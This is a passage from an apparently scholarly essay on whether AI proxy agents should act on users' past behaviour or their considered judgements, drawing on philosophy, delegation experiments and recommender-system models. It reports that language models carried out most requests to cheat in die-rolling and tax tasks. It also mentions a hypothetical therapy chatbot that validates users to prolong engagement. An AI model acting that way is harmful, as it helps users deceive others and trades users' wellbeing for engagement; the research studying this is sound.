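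Those 237 people revised their choices 46.0% of the time when the choices were inconsistent. About half the time, the screen showed a pair that was already consistent, and they revised only 1.9% of the time, so they weren't just changing whatever they were asked about. By the end of the second session, their choices contained 8.4% of the possible mismatches between descriptions, down from 22.4%, and 5.3% of the possible circular preferences, down from 38.1%. Pointing out an inconsistency still implies that something needs fixing, and Benjamin and colleagues accept that no design of this kind can entirely avoid the problem.

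Support for one principle did not increase. It concerns whether things that might have happened, but didn't, should affect a choice. This seems close to what divides people over the Allais bets, where the pairs differ only in what happens on the 89 balls that can't affect the comparison.

Herweg and colleagues suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck had made the principles look too good by showing them next to silly ones. They left out the silly ones and chose bets in which avoiding regret gave people a reason to be inconsistent. They also let participants revisit all their choices, not only those that conflicted with a principle they had endorsed. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up changing the bets and endorsing the principle, and as intentional if she kept the bets and ended up not endorsing it. About a quarter of the observed patterns were violations of these two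 kinds, and nearly 70% of those were intentional. About half of the participants could be classified individually, and 52% of these intentionally broke at least one principle.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because people seem willing to call an inconsistency a mistake when they see no reason for it, and much less willing when they do. Herweg and colleagues picked bets that gave people a reason to be inconsistent, so their 70% is probably too high for ordinary choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck's 47% may likewise be too high for choices that people feel strongly about. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's online participants, who had changed every inconsistent choice to match the rule, said those choices had been the hardest to make.

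A lot depends on what the traveller says when the agent shows her the record. If she didn't know she was missing 1 flight in 10 and can't think why she leaves so late, her 50 minutes is probably a mistake by her own standards. But she might answer that she hates sitting at the gate and would rather miss a flight now and then. In that case her considered judgement is closer to 50 minutes than she first said, and the agent has no conflict to resolve.

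A developer can't apply a standard correction instead of asking users what they think they should do. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that reconsidering removed about 70% of the random error in their students' choices. They found no systematic change in how cautious the students were, although that estimate is noisy. These students' revisions therefore don't support a correction that pushes every user towards more risk, or towards less.

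### Acting on the desire one endorses

If people would correct a choice, an agent has a reason to show them the conflict. It needs a further reason to act on the corrected choice when their old habit persists. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave one in his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*.

Frankfurt observes that people have desires about their own desires. Wanting a cigarette is a first-order desire, and wanting not to want one is a second-order desire. He calls a second-order desire a volition when a person wants a particular desire to move her to act. He describes an addict who craves a drug but also wants to stay off it, and who wants to act on the second desire. If he acts on the craving anyway, he can truthfully say that the force moving him isn't really his own, even though the craving is in his own head. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who may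 have the same two desires but doesn't care which one he acts on.

The traveller's desires conflict as the addict's do, but more mildly. She wants to stay in bed, but she also wants a calm trip and a seat on the plane, and she would like the second desire to get her up. An agent that copies her past behaviour treats her as a wanton, because it counts how often each desire has won and ignores which one she wants to win. On Frankfurt's view, following her judgement respects her as a person who governs herself, even if her 90 minutes is too long.

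An agent that copies her also copies the effects of an obstacle it doesn't face. She is tired at six in the morning, but the agent isn't, and it could order the taxi the night before. There is little reason to train it not to follow a plan it can carry out. The same goes for someone who means to stop watching videos at eleven and rarely does.

People can also revise their judgement about what they should do when they are given a reason. If the agent tells the traveller that the security queue is rarely longer than ten minutes, she may decide that she should allow 70 minutes instead of 90. Her record of allowing 50 will change only if she behaves differently, which is hard once the agent has taken over the booking.

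Frankfurt's account also limits what the agent may do. He describes a therapist who wants to crave a drug so that he can understand his patients, but does not want to take it. The therapist has a second-order desire without a volition, and an agent that bought him the drug would badly misunderstand him. Similarly, a user who wishes she were the kind of person who liked opera may not want tickets. The agent needs evidence that she wants the desire to lead to action, and her speaking well of the desire is not enough.

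The philosopher Gary Watson questioned why second-order desires should have any special authority, since they are only more desires and a person's third-order desires could conflict with them. He thought a person's values matter instead, meaning what she judges to be worth doing, and these judgements needn't be about her desires. His view suits the traveller slightly better, because her 90 minutes is a judgement about airports and not about her own mind. Frankfurt later answered the problem of ever-higher desires by saying that a person can commit herself to a desire decisively and without reservation, which makes it pointless to ask about higher ones. On either view, an agent should defer much less to a half-hearted remark than to a settled conviction.

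### Is the judgement her own?

The traveller may say 90 minutes because it sounds responsible, or because her father always said it. These are different problems.

An answer she gives only for show isn't her judgement, so the difficulty is the practical one of detecting the pretence. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish deliberate attempts to look good from self-deception. An agent could deal with the first by making plain what her answer would commit her to. "Shall I book the taxi 40 minutes earlier from now on?" is harder to answer for show than "how early should people get to the airport?", because if she says yes she will have to get up earlier. Self-deception is harder to deal with, since someone who sincerely believes she is an early riser will say yes and mean it.

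If she took the number from her father, she still holds the judgement, and the objection is that it isn't authentically hers. But hardly anyone works out such opinions from scratch, and habits have outside sources too. Her 50 minutes may have come from a taxi app's default. A better test is whether she still agrees with the judgement once she sees where it came from and what she gives up by following it.

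What a person thinks he should do, even after reflection, can be worse than what he does. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, because everyone around him has taught him that helping Jim is theft. He helps Jim anyway and thinks he is wicked for doing so. An agent that followed Huck's considered judgement would betray Jim, and asking Huck to reflect might only make him surer. Philosophers often use Huck to argue that a person's conduct can show more of what he cares about than his principles do. His case is extreme, because acting on his judgement would ruin someone else's life, and an agent would have other reasons not to do that. But smaller versions are surely common. Someone may believe she should answer e-mail at midnight because others in her industry believe it, and be right not to do it.

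Users may get their view of what they should do from the agent itself. In nearly a third of the online violations of a nonsensical rule, people changed their bets to fit the rule, taking guidance from whoever had put it on the screen. If an agent proposes a principle, tells users they have broken it and asks whether they want to be consistent, a fair number will say yes whatever the principle is. The agent would do better to show users two of their own choices and let them supply any principle themselves, as Benjamin and colleagues did, and to offer keeping both choices as a normal answer.

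### The person who plans and the person who gets up

Suppose a traveller makes plans in the evening, then stays in bed the next morning. She is as much herself in the morning as she was when she made the plans, so an agent needs a reason to follow the plans rather than her later behaviour.

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly makes a strong case for the other side in *On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment* (2000). She describes Emily, who has always thought she should take a doctorate in chemistry. Emily starts one, feels restless and sad, and eventually quits on an impulse, still believing that she ought to stay. Arpaly thinks Emily may be acting rationally, because she is responding to good reasons that her considered judgement has missed. An agent that followed Emily's judgement would re-enrol her despite those reasons.

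One reply is that the traveller doesn't have to form her considered judgement in the evening. She can consider the question after a bad night, or at the gate with an hour to spare, and take into account how the morning feels. If she still says 90 minutes, the complaint that the planner is ignoring the person who gets up is much weaker. Benjamin and colleagues tried a modest version of this by holding a second session weeks after the first, which gave people a fresh chance to disagree with their earlier answers. An agent could ask at different times of day and treat an answer that changes with the hour as unsettled.

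This reply works less well for Emily, who has been thinking about her doctorate for years and still gets it wrong. She needs someone to point out how miserable she has been. An agent could do that from her behaviour. She skips the laboratory and is cheerful only at weekends, and she ought to take this into account when she judges what to do. The agent would use her conduct to question her judgement but leave the decision to her. If it copied her conduct instead, it would keep her enrolled but skipping the laboratory, which serves neither her judgement nor the reasons behind her impulse.

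I wouldn't say that this answers Arpaly completely.

Some people will stick to a bad plan out of pride even after hearing the evidence, and an agent that defers to their judgement will help them carry it out.

### Results that feel alien

Suppose the agent books early taxis, and the traveller takes them and starts catching every flight. She may still feel that a more organised person is living her life, which is the alienation Clatterbuck and colleagues warn about. If her real attitude to risk is the one she has lived by for years, her agent now acts against it on every trip.

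Frankfurt's addict suggests a reply. He feels alienated from something he does all the time, so doing something frequently doesn't make a person identify with it. The traveller may feel more like herself in the early taxi than she did running to the gate and apologising. People who ask a friend to hide their cigarettes usually still see their health as their own, even though the friend helped.

The objection is stronger when the value of a result depends on the user's own effort, as it hardly does when booking a taxi. She may think she should write to her mother every week and almost never do it. An agent could send a warm letter in her style each Sunday, which would match her judgement about how often her mother should hear from her. But she thinks that *she* should write, and a letter she had no part in doesn't meet that standard. The agent can follow her judgement only by helping her write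 the letters herself, perhaps by keeping Sunday afternoon free and reminding her what her mother asked last time.

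## How do people want a machine that acts for them to behave?

A user may want her agent to behave differently both from how she behaves and from how she thinks she herself should behave. For example, someone who drives fast and sees nothing wrong with it may still want a self-driving car that drives slowly. Several groups of researchers have let people choose or instruct a machine that acts for them, and have compared the result with what people do themselves.

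### Cars that drive more carefully than their owners

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested the common assumption that a self-driving car should adopt its owner's style. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile course in a simulator and later returned as passengers. In each of four test situations from the course, they watched the car drive in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. Nobody told them that one of the styles was theirs. Basu and colleagues had also changed the scenery and smoothed the steering, because some people in a pilot had recognised their own driving by their trouble with the simulator's brakes.

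After each ride, the students rated how much they would like that style for everyday use and how similar it was to their own driving. Basu and colleagues scored each style for defensiveness, which was higher if, for example, the car kept further from the one ahead or took turns more slowly. On average, students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). They also tended to prefer whichever style they believed was theirs, and the defensiveness scores of the preferred and believed styles had a correlation of 0.86. But depending on the situation, 46% to 67% of students failed to pick out their own driving, and the correlation between believed and actual defensiveness was only 0.40. One student, watching a replay of their own driving, said the car had left "a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

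Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. The ratings fit another explanation about equally well. Students rated liking and similarity in the same interview, so a student who liked how the car drove may have assumed that she drives that way too. If Basu and colleagues are right, her preference depends on a mistake about how she drives, and correcting it might change what she wants. Correcting her would probably change nothing if she liked the ride first and then assumed it matched her driving. The obvious test is to tell students which style was theirs and ask them again.

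The preference for defensive driving was also less uniform than the average suggests. Six of the fifteen students preferred their own style every time. The difference between the style students preferred and their own was significant in only two of the four situations, and in one of the others, students on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own. The overall test also treated the ratings as about 60 separate observations, although they came from only 15 people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

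A more recent experiment let people adjust the car themselves. Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, put 14 people in a Volkswagen cabin on a moving platform. The participants first drove along a simulated motorway, then let the car drive while they changed settings such as its following distance. The automated driving they chose was slower and smoother than their own, stayed closer to the middle of the lane and left bigger gaps. Shah and colleagues give no significance tests. Some of the difference probably comes from the machine's skill rather than anyone's preference, because a computer holds the middle of a lane better than most people do and the participants could not set it to drift.

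Shah and colleagues also compared participants' manual and chosen styles with an average, and report that for most participants the two were roughly opposite. If the average covered both kinds of driving, a shared shift towards caution would produce the same pattern, so this doesn't show that the fastest drivers wanted the slowest cars.

People may want cautious cars without thinking they drive badly. Unlike a driver, a passenger doesn't know when the car is about to brake, and Basu and colleagues point to earlier work in which people preferred lower speeds when they weren't in control. A passenger can also read, so she loses less time on a slow trip. Someone with steady values could therefore drive fast but want to be driven slowly, and a car that copied her driving would be copying a choice she made in different circumstances. This objection has less force for the traveller's airport taxi,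 because she is a passenger whoever books the ride, and she waits at the same gate.

The driving studies do suggest a better kind of behaviour to learn from. When someone sets her car to keep a long gap, and leaves it that way on days when she is late, she has made a choice about the agent and paid for it in time. The argument that choices are good evidence because they cost something then favours the style she sets over the way she used to drive. (A simulator is a poor place to observe this, since nobody in it has anywhere to be.)

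### Agents that make fairer offers

A passenger's nerves can't explain why people would make an agent more generous than they are. In 2016, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, in *Do As I Say, Not As I Do*, reported an experiment in which 194 people divided lottery tickets with a stranger online. Each had 20 tickets for a $30 prize and decided how many to offer. In one version, the ultimatum game, neither player gets anything if the stranger rejects the offer. In the other, the impunity game, a stranger who rejects the offer gets nothing but the proposer keeps her share. Some people made their offers directly, and others programmed an agent, which just meant telling it what to offer. (A computer script played all the strangers, though the participants didn't know this.)

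People who programmed an agent offered 7.09 tickets on average, and people who played directly offered 6.33 (p = 0.042). The effect is small, accounting for about 2% of the variance in offers that other factors leave unexplained, compared with about 20% for whether someone had scored as cooperative in an earlier test. People also offered less when they believed an agent was answering for the stranger (6.29 tickets) than when they believed a human was answering (7.13). If the two effects simply add up, bargaining would be no fairer if everyone used agents than if nobody did.

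Distance from other people usually makes us less generous, but people in this experiment were more generous when they acted through an agent. De Melo and colleagues suggest that someone who programs an agent thinks more abstractly about the situation, so she is less tempted by the short-term reward of keeping a few more tickets. They also suggest that she thinks of her reputation, because an agent may go on representing her to many other people. But everyone in the experiment was anonymous and met each stranger only once, so reputation can't have mattered much unless people protect it out of habit.

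In a second experiment, described in *Increasing Fairness by Delegating Decisions to Autonomous Agents*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch had 145 people respond to unfair offers of only 2 or 3 tickets out of 20. Those who decided on the spot accepted 53% of these offers. Others programmed an agent by marking in advance which of the possible offers it should accept, and their agents accepted 37%. Others gave the same kind of instructions to a human representative, who accepted 38%, so using a machine rather than a person made hardly any difference.

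In *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) later removed the representative. People who stated their decisions in advance also accepted fewer unfair offers than people who decided on the spot, so the effect seems to come from deciding ahead. Someone who faces an offer of 3 tickets compares 3 tickets with nothing, while someone who has to answer every offer from 0 to 20 needs to choose a minimum, and a norm such as "at least a third" gives her one.

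An agent that copies its user again has the problem of two conflicting records. The conflict here isn't quite the present bias that keeps the traveller in bed, because people programmed their agents just before they played.

It is less clear that the advance decision is better. When an agent turns down 3 tickets in the impunity game, its owner loses them and the stranger keeps 17, so the division becomes more unequal. In a bargaining task in de Melo and colleagues' 2018 paper, people who programmed an agent were less likely to reach any agreement with an unfair opponent. Some people would be proud of an agent that refuses a bad deal and others would rather have had the money, but we can't tell from these experiments which kind the participants were.

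Deciding ahead doesn't always make people fairer, either. De Melo and colleagues cite work by Grosz and others in which people programmed agents to negotiate harder than they did in person, and work by Elmalech and others in which programming led people to favour themselves more. Perhaps planning makes people apply whatever rule seems to suit the task, such as being fair when sharing a windfall with a stranger or getting a good price when trading.

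*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) tested cooperation in a game about shared risk. Each player in a group of six started with 40 units of money and could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot reached 120, everyone kept what they had left; otherwise, there was a 90% chance that they all lost it. Eight of 12 groups reached the target when people played directly, compared with 20 of 23 when each player acted through an agent, which they either picked from five ready-made ones or configured themselves. With so few groups, the difference could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.2).

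Most players who configured an agent made it cooperate. About 31% had it pay the fair share of 2 units every round, and 41% had it pay when the others were falling short. Only 8% had it pay nothing. Fernández Domingos and colleagues think of such an agent as a commitment device, which keeps to the plan even when its owner would have been tempted to pay less, or angry at someone who did. They link this to another study by de Melo and colleagues, in which people who acted through machines thought more about long-term consequences and cooperated more.

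Most of these players still said they would rather make their own decisions next time. They may have misjudged what serves them. But fixing an agent's decisions in advance prevents people from changing their minds as well as from giving in to temptation, and these players had watched for ten rounds without being able to intervene. They may have been glad of a plan but wanted to be able to change it.

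### Instructions to cheat

People sometimes instruct a machine to behave worse than they do. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) asked 597 Americans to report the results of ten die rolls and paid them one cent per point reported. Always reporting a six would earn 60 cents, while the actual rolls came to 35. Some people reported the rolls themselves. The others had to delegate the reports to a simple program, using one of three randomly assigned ways of instructing it.

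| Way of reporting | What the participant had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Report each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Say what the machine should report for each number from 1 to 6 | about 75% |
| Examples | Choose one of three sets of example reports: honest, somewhat inflated or all sixes | about 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

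The figures were nearly the same among those who chose to delegate in a second experiment, in which 801 people took part.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral discomfort of cheating, which comes partly from having to see oneself as a cheat. Someone who tells a machine to report every 1 as a 6 can hardly avoid knowing that she is cheating, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details of the lying to the machine. This can't fully explain the pattern, because a quarter of the people who had to write explicit rules wrote dishonest ones, which Köbis and colleagues hadn't anticipated.

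The 15% figure probably overstates the dishonesty. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. Some participants may have chosen a middle setting because it seemed a reasonable compromise. But the main results held when Köbis and colleagues relabelled the ends of the dial, and when they looked at the size of the reports instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

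People's instructions depend heavily on the means of giving them, which they wouldn't if they simply expressed what people think they should do. The people with the dial were presumably as honest as those who reported their own rolls, and it is hard to believe they thought they *should* inflate their earnings. So in this case people's conduct was closer to their likely judgement than their instructions were, and "do as I say, not as I do" would have been a bad rule for the machine.

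There is less of a conflict with the bargaining experiments than there seems to be. When de Melo's participants programmed an agent, they had to say exactly what it should offer or accept, which most resembles writing rules, the most honest of the three ways to delegate. They also had more room to improve. People who made offers directly kept about two thirds of the tickets, whereas nearly everyone who reported their own die rolls was honest already. (It probably helped that the die appeared on a screen, where people had less privacy than with a real one.)

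Most people now instruct agents in ordinary language. In a further experiment, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for both a human and a machine. The writers classed about 25% of their own instructions as asking for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for machines. Independent readers put the share at 40%, so some writers may have understated the cheating they asked for. In a similar experiment about declaring income, where the tax went to the Red Cross, people wanted machines to declare 83% of the income and humans to declare 85%.

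The bigger difference was in how often the agents complied. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though they earned more by complying. The language models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task. Developers have since replaced the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these rates may not hold for current ones. But a human assistant might refuse a bad instruction, and an agent that treats every instruction as the user's considered view removes that check.

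The same problem can arise when people choose an agent instead of instructing one. In an additional experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people who picked an agent after seeing how it had reported past rolls preferred the dishonest ones. This weakens the earlier suggestion that an owner's choice of car is good evidence of how the car should drive. A person gives something up when she chooses an agent, but her choice can also let her benefit from conduct she would be ashamed of in herself.

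An agent can partly avoid this by spelling out what a vague goal would mean in practice. It is much harder to say yes to "Shall I report this 2 as a 6?" than to "Shall I aim for profit?" A driver who moves a slider to "sporty" may not have pictured how close she will be to the car in front, so her car could show her the gap before she confirms. If she still wants it, she has at least chosen it knowingly, though the people in the other car might reasonably object.

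### What people would hand over

After both doing the task themselves and delegating it, 74% of participants in the written-instruction experiments said they would rather do it themselves in future. But reporting die rolls is an unusual task to delegate, and people are more willing to hand over some tasks than others. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. It covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person rated one task from each area. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

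Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37. Mental health and emotional support had the lowest, at 1.51, and 32% of answers in that area were "none". Across all tasks, only 15% of answers were for handing over everything.

Trust in the agent to complete the task was the strongest predictor of these answers. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, was associated with almost half a point more delegation. People who worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling wanted to delegate a little less. Trust rests largely on a belief about what machines can do, and that belief could be wrong in the same way as the traveller's belief about queues. If someone wants an agent to handle her symptoms because she overrates it, her preference doesn't show that the agent should handle them.

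People also described how they would like the AI to do the task. In about 66% of the descriptions they asked for help or suggestions, in 48% they asked the AI to carry something out, and in 26% they asked for both. Wheeler and colleagues emphasise that people often want to keep the final say, but people explicitly asked for approval, a choice or a veto in only 9% of the descriptions. Perhaps the others took it for granted. In another 16%, people wanted the AI to adapt to them, a category that combines preferences, history and goals. The traveller's history suggests 50 minutes and her goal may well require 90, so a request to adapt to her doesn't specify which of them an agent should use.

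*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that question by separating what an adviser recommends from the reasons it gives. In the study, 121 people in the United States and Britain filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight dilemmas. Three AI advisers answered each one. In one dilemma, a person has to choose between going to a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For someone who puts caring for others above achievement, the first adviser would say to go because being there shows that you care. The second would also say to go, but because it is good for your reputation. The third would say to stay at home because looking after a friendship includes not wearing yourself out.

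When people chose which adviser they would want to ask, they picked the third kind 40% of the time, the first 31% and the second 29%. They seem to have liked an adviser that shared their values but disagreed about what to do. However, Park and colleagues inferred each person's decision from the questionnaire, not from what she said she would do. A person who puts her friends first may still plan to stay at home and work, in which case the adviser that was supposed to disagree with her would have agreed.

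The preference didn't carry over when Park and colleagues asked the same people which adviser, if any, they would use for new tasks, such as responding to a conflict with someone close to them or screening job candidates. No adviser was clearly ahead. People turned down all three in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, and in 38% when it would act for them on the same tasks. The refusal rate was 27% for drafting messages to friends. The tasks were imaginary, and people hadn't seen how the advisers would handle them, so some may have refused out of caution. But people can reasonably enjoy hearing the case against their own decision without wanting anyone to act on it.

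The people with the clearest values were especially reluctant to let an adviser draft for them. Park and colleagues measured how much more weight each person gave to one of the competing values than to the other. The third of people with the smallest differences refused a draft 16% of the time, compared with 41% for the third with the largest. An agent could probably match the values of people with clear priorities most easily, but they may not see why they need help with a message when they already know what they want to say.

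## What happens when a system learns from clicks and ratings?

The people in those experiments deliberately instructed or chose a machine, but most software that adapts to its users does so by recording what they do. The best-tested example is the recommender system, a program that picks which films, posts or products to show someone. Its track record gives some idea of what would happen to a user whose agent learned only from her behaviour.

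In *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) complained that developers had come to prefer clicks and purchases to ratings and surveys, and ignored what users said when it conflicted with what users did. Developers preferred clicks because people produce them without any extra effort and they predict later behaviour very well. But Neil Hunt of Netflix had pointed out in 2014 that the company's main measure, whether people watch films, can't distinguish someone who gets value from the service from someone who is addicted to it.

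Ekstrand and Willemsen see two possible explanations when a user says one thing and does another. Her clicks look the same in both cases. She may not understand what she wants, in which case it makes sense for a recommender to ignore what she says. Or she may be unhappy with her behaviour and want to change it, in which case recommendations based on that behaviour will reinforce it.

A feed is an imperfect comparison for a proxy agent because the company that runs it earns money from attention, whereas a proxy agent is supposed to have no aims of its own. If a feed leaves its users worse off, we need to know how much of the harm comes from the company's interests and how much from learning from behaviour, because a proxy agent could still cause the second kind.

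### Films that people rent and don't watch

Psychologists say a person has a want/should conflict when she wants something pleasant now but knows that something else would be better for her in the long run. Present bias, the extra weight people give to whatever is immediate, predicts that she will choose the "should" option more often when choosing for next week than when choosing for tonight.

Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, looked for this pattern in the records of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented out DVDs by post. Customers paid a flat monthly fee to keep three films at home for as long as they liked. Each kept an ordered list of films she wanted, and when she returned a film, the company posted the next one on the list. She was choosing for the future when she made the list, but for the present when she picked which film at home to watch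 first.

Milkman and colleagues placed films between "want" and "should" by asking 145 American volunteers to rate how much short-term and long-term value each one offered. They used genre, age and other features to extend the ratings to the whole catalogue of 17,258 films. Documentaries scored high on "should", while horror films and comedies scored low.

Over four months in 2006, 4,474 customers rented 101,545 films, and they kept the "should" films slightly longer. The estimates imply that the same customer would keep the most extreme "should" film, an Oscar-winning 1942 documentary about a wartime campaign in Papua New Guinea, 17% (about a day and a half) longer than the film at the other extreme, *Alien vs. Predator*. When customers had rented two films in a row, they returned the second one first 13.3% of the time if the first was more of a "should" film than the second, and 11.3% of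 the time if it was less of one.

These effects are small. When Milkman and colleagues analysed customers individually, about 55% kept "should" films longer, compared with the roughly 50% expected by chance. Return dates are also only an indirect measure of viewing, and a score from American volunteers doesn't show that a particular Australian customer thought she ought to watch a documentary. The finding still matters because the delay shrank as customers gained experience. If keeping the documentary for later were simply the best way to enjoy it, experienced customers would have little reason to do it less.

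An agent choosing films for one of these customers would have two records of her behaviour, her list and the order in which she watched the films. It would send more documentaries if it followed the list. A streaming service mostly has the second kind of record, since people often pick a film and start it in the same minute.

### Why more engagement can mean less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. Her host may conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, while she is hoping someone will move it out of reach. If she had eaten salad instead, the same inference would probably be right.

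In their mathematical model, a user has two decision systems. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 looks ahead and decides whether to open the app. If an item appeals to system 1, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to leave.

Four numbers describe her situation. While she is still interested, an item is worth $\bar v$ to system 2 on average. The time it takes would be worth $W$ to her if she spent it on something else, such as sleep. After each item, she stays interested with probability $q$, so content with a high $q$ satisfies her for a long time. The probability that an item appeals to system 1 is $p$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

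Her visit has two phases. In the first she is interested, and she sees $1/(1-q)$ items on average, with a net gain of $\bar v - W$ from each. In the second she has had enough but can't leave until an item fails to appeal to system 1. This phase lasts $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each one costs her $W$. Her expected benefit from a visit is therefore

$$\frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

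and the expected length of the visit, which is what the company can see, is

$$\frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The second phase lowers her benefit and lengthens her visit. If the benefit would be negative, system 2 doesn't open the app.

Suppose $W$ is 1, $\bar v$ is 1.5 and $q$ is 0.9, so she is interested for 10 items and gains 5 from them. The table shows what happens as the company makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

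| Moreishness ($p$) | Items she sees after she has had enough | Length of visit | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | (she stays away) | 0 | 0 |

A company that tracks visit length will see steady improvement until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only the content's moreishness changes, the longest visits come from the content that leaves her no better off, whatever the values of the other parameters.

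Longer visits can also be good for her. If the company found content that kept her interested for 14 items instead of 10, her visit would last 14 items and she would gain 7. In the third row of the table, her visit also lasted 14 items, but she gained only 1.

Moreish content may also be more valuable. Suppose that in the same example each item's value to system 2 rises with moreishness, so that $\bar v$ is $1.5 + p$. As the company makes its content more moreish, her visits get longer and her benefit grows at first, peaking at about 9.7 when she sees 12 items. Beyond that, the company can stretch her visits to about 24 items, but by then her benefit has fallen to zero. Engagement is a good guide to what she gets out of the service up to the peak, but the company couldn't tell from the length of her visits that it had passed it.

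The company in this model wants only to benefit its users and doesn't care about profit. It goes wrong because it infers what they want from what they do. Kleinberg and colleagues add that a browser plug-in that reordered a feed on the user's behalf would have the same problem if it saw only her activity. Such a plug-in is much like a proxy agent, so the result applies to proxy agents too. An agent that collects news for its user and measures its success by how much she reads could waste her evenings even if it served no one else's interests.

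However, the model doesn't show that we should side with system 2, because it assumes this from the start. Kleinberg and colleagues mention that one could describe the user as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to treat system 2's as her actual ones. That is reasonable in the potato chip case. But Arpaly's student Emily quits her doctorate on an impulse, and the same assumption would count this as a lapse even if quitting is the right decision.

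The user in the model also knows before she opens the app how much a visit will be worth to her, even allowing for her own weakness, so she never visits expecting to be worse off. Real people often wrongly expect to keep their resolutions. Someone who thinks she will look at her phone for only five minutes could keep opening the app long after it stopped being worth it, and her daily visits would be mistaken for a sign that she was satisfied.

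Still, the model gives an agent a reason to treat some choices as better evidence than others. In the model, system 2 decides whether to start using a service, while system 1 strongly influences whether to continue. Returning to a service after a week away is therefore better evidence of its value to the user than staying an extra hour, although people also open apps out of habit.

### How a user can retrain the system

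A user who dislikes what a system has learned from her behaviour could try to teach it something else. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses when this is worth the effort. In its model, the user's system 2 determines whether she engages with an item, and her system 1 determines for how long. The algorithm optimises for long engagement without being told which kind of user it is serving.

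One of Shirali's examples is a person who puts on music while working. She wants calm music, but she also likes a singer whose songs distract her and keep her listening. If she accepts the singer's songs whenever the service suggests them, the service will keep suggesting them. She can refuse them to show that she is in a different mood, but then she has to go without music for a while and miss songs she somewhat enjoys.

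Write $r_b$ for what a session of calm music is worth to her and $r_a$ for what the singer is worth. When enough other listeners want the singer, one mild hint from her won't change the suggestions, and refusing pays only if she looks far enough ahead. The number of interactions she has to take into account must be greater than

$$\frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 5, she needs to look only 2 interactions ahead. She needs to look 5 ahead if the singer is worth 8, and 10 ahead if the singer is worth 9. She has to look furthest ahead when the tempting option is nearly as good as the one she prefers, because she gives up a lot now for a small improvement later. A user who doesn't look that far ahead will accept whatever the algorithm offers, and the small losses add up over time.

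Shirali finds that this is easier when the user can send a signal that is deliberately made slightly inconvenient. The service could add a button whose only use is to show that she doesn't want this kind of suggestion. Suppose the singer is worth 8 and holds her attention twice as long as calm music does, and pressing the button lowers her payoff by 1. She then needs to look 3.5 interactions ahead instead of 5. The button works because it lets her object to a kind of suggestion without turning down everything she half likes.

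The same model applies to chatbots. Shirali imagines a therapy chatbot that keeps conversations going by validating whatever the user feels, even if this delays the user's progress. To change how the chatbot responds, the user would have to leave comforting conversations at a time when she may be least able to.

A proxy agent isn't trying to keep her listening, so the two shouldn't be in conflict. She could tell it "calm music while I'm working". But if its developer has built it to learn from behaviour alone, she again has to teach it by example, by doing what she finds difficult. The traveller would have to get up early for several weeks to teach her agent that she wants to. The model's assumption that system 2 fully controls whether to engage at all is also optimistic, because someone who can't refuse the first song can't signal her preference by refusing it.

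### Recommending what people would ideally read

A developer can ask people what they ideally want instead of inferring it from their behaviour. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built and compared two recommenders, one for what people actually wanted to read and one for what they ideally wanted to read.

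Khambatta and colleagues first showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles. For each article, participants answered "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" on a 100-point scale. Participants also said how likely they were to read it now and to save it for later. The researchers trained models on the read-now and save-for-later answers about 42 of the articles to predict how much each person actually and ideally wanted to read the other ten.

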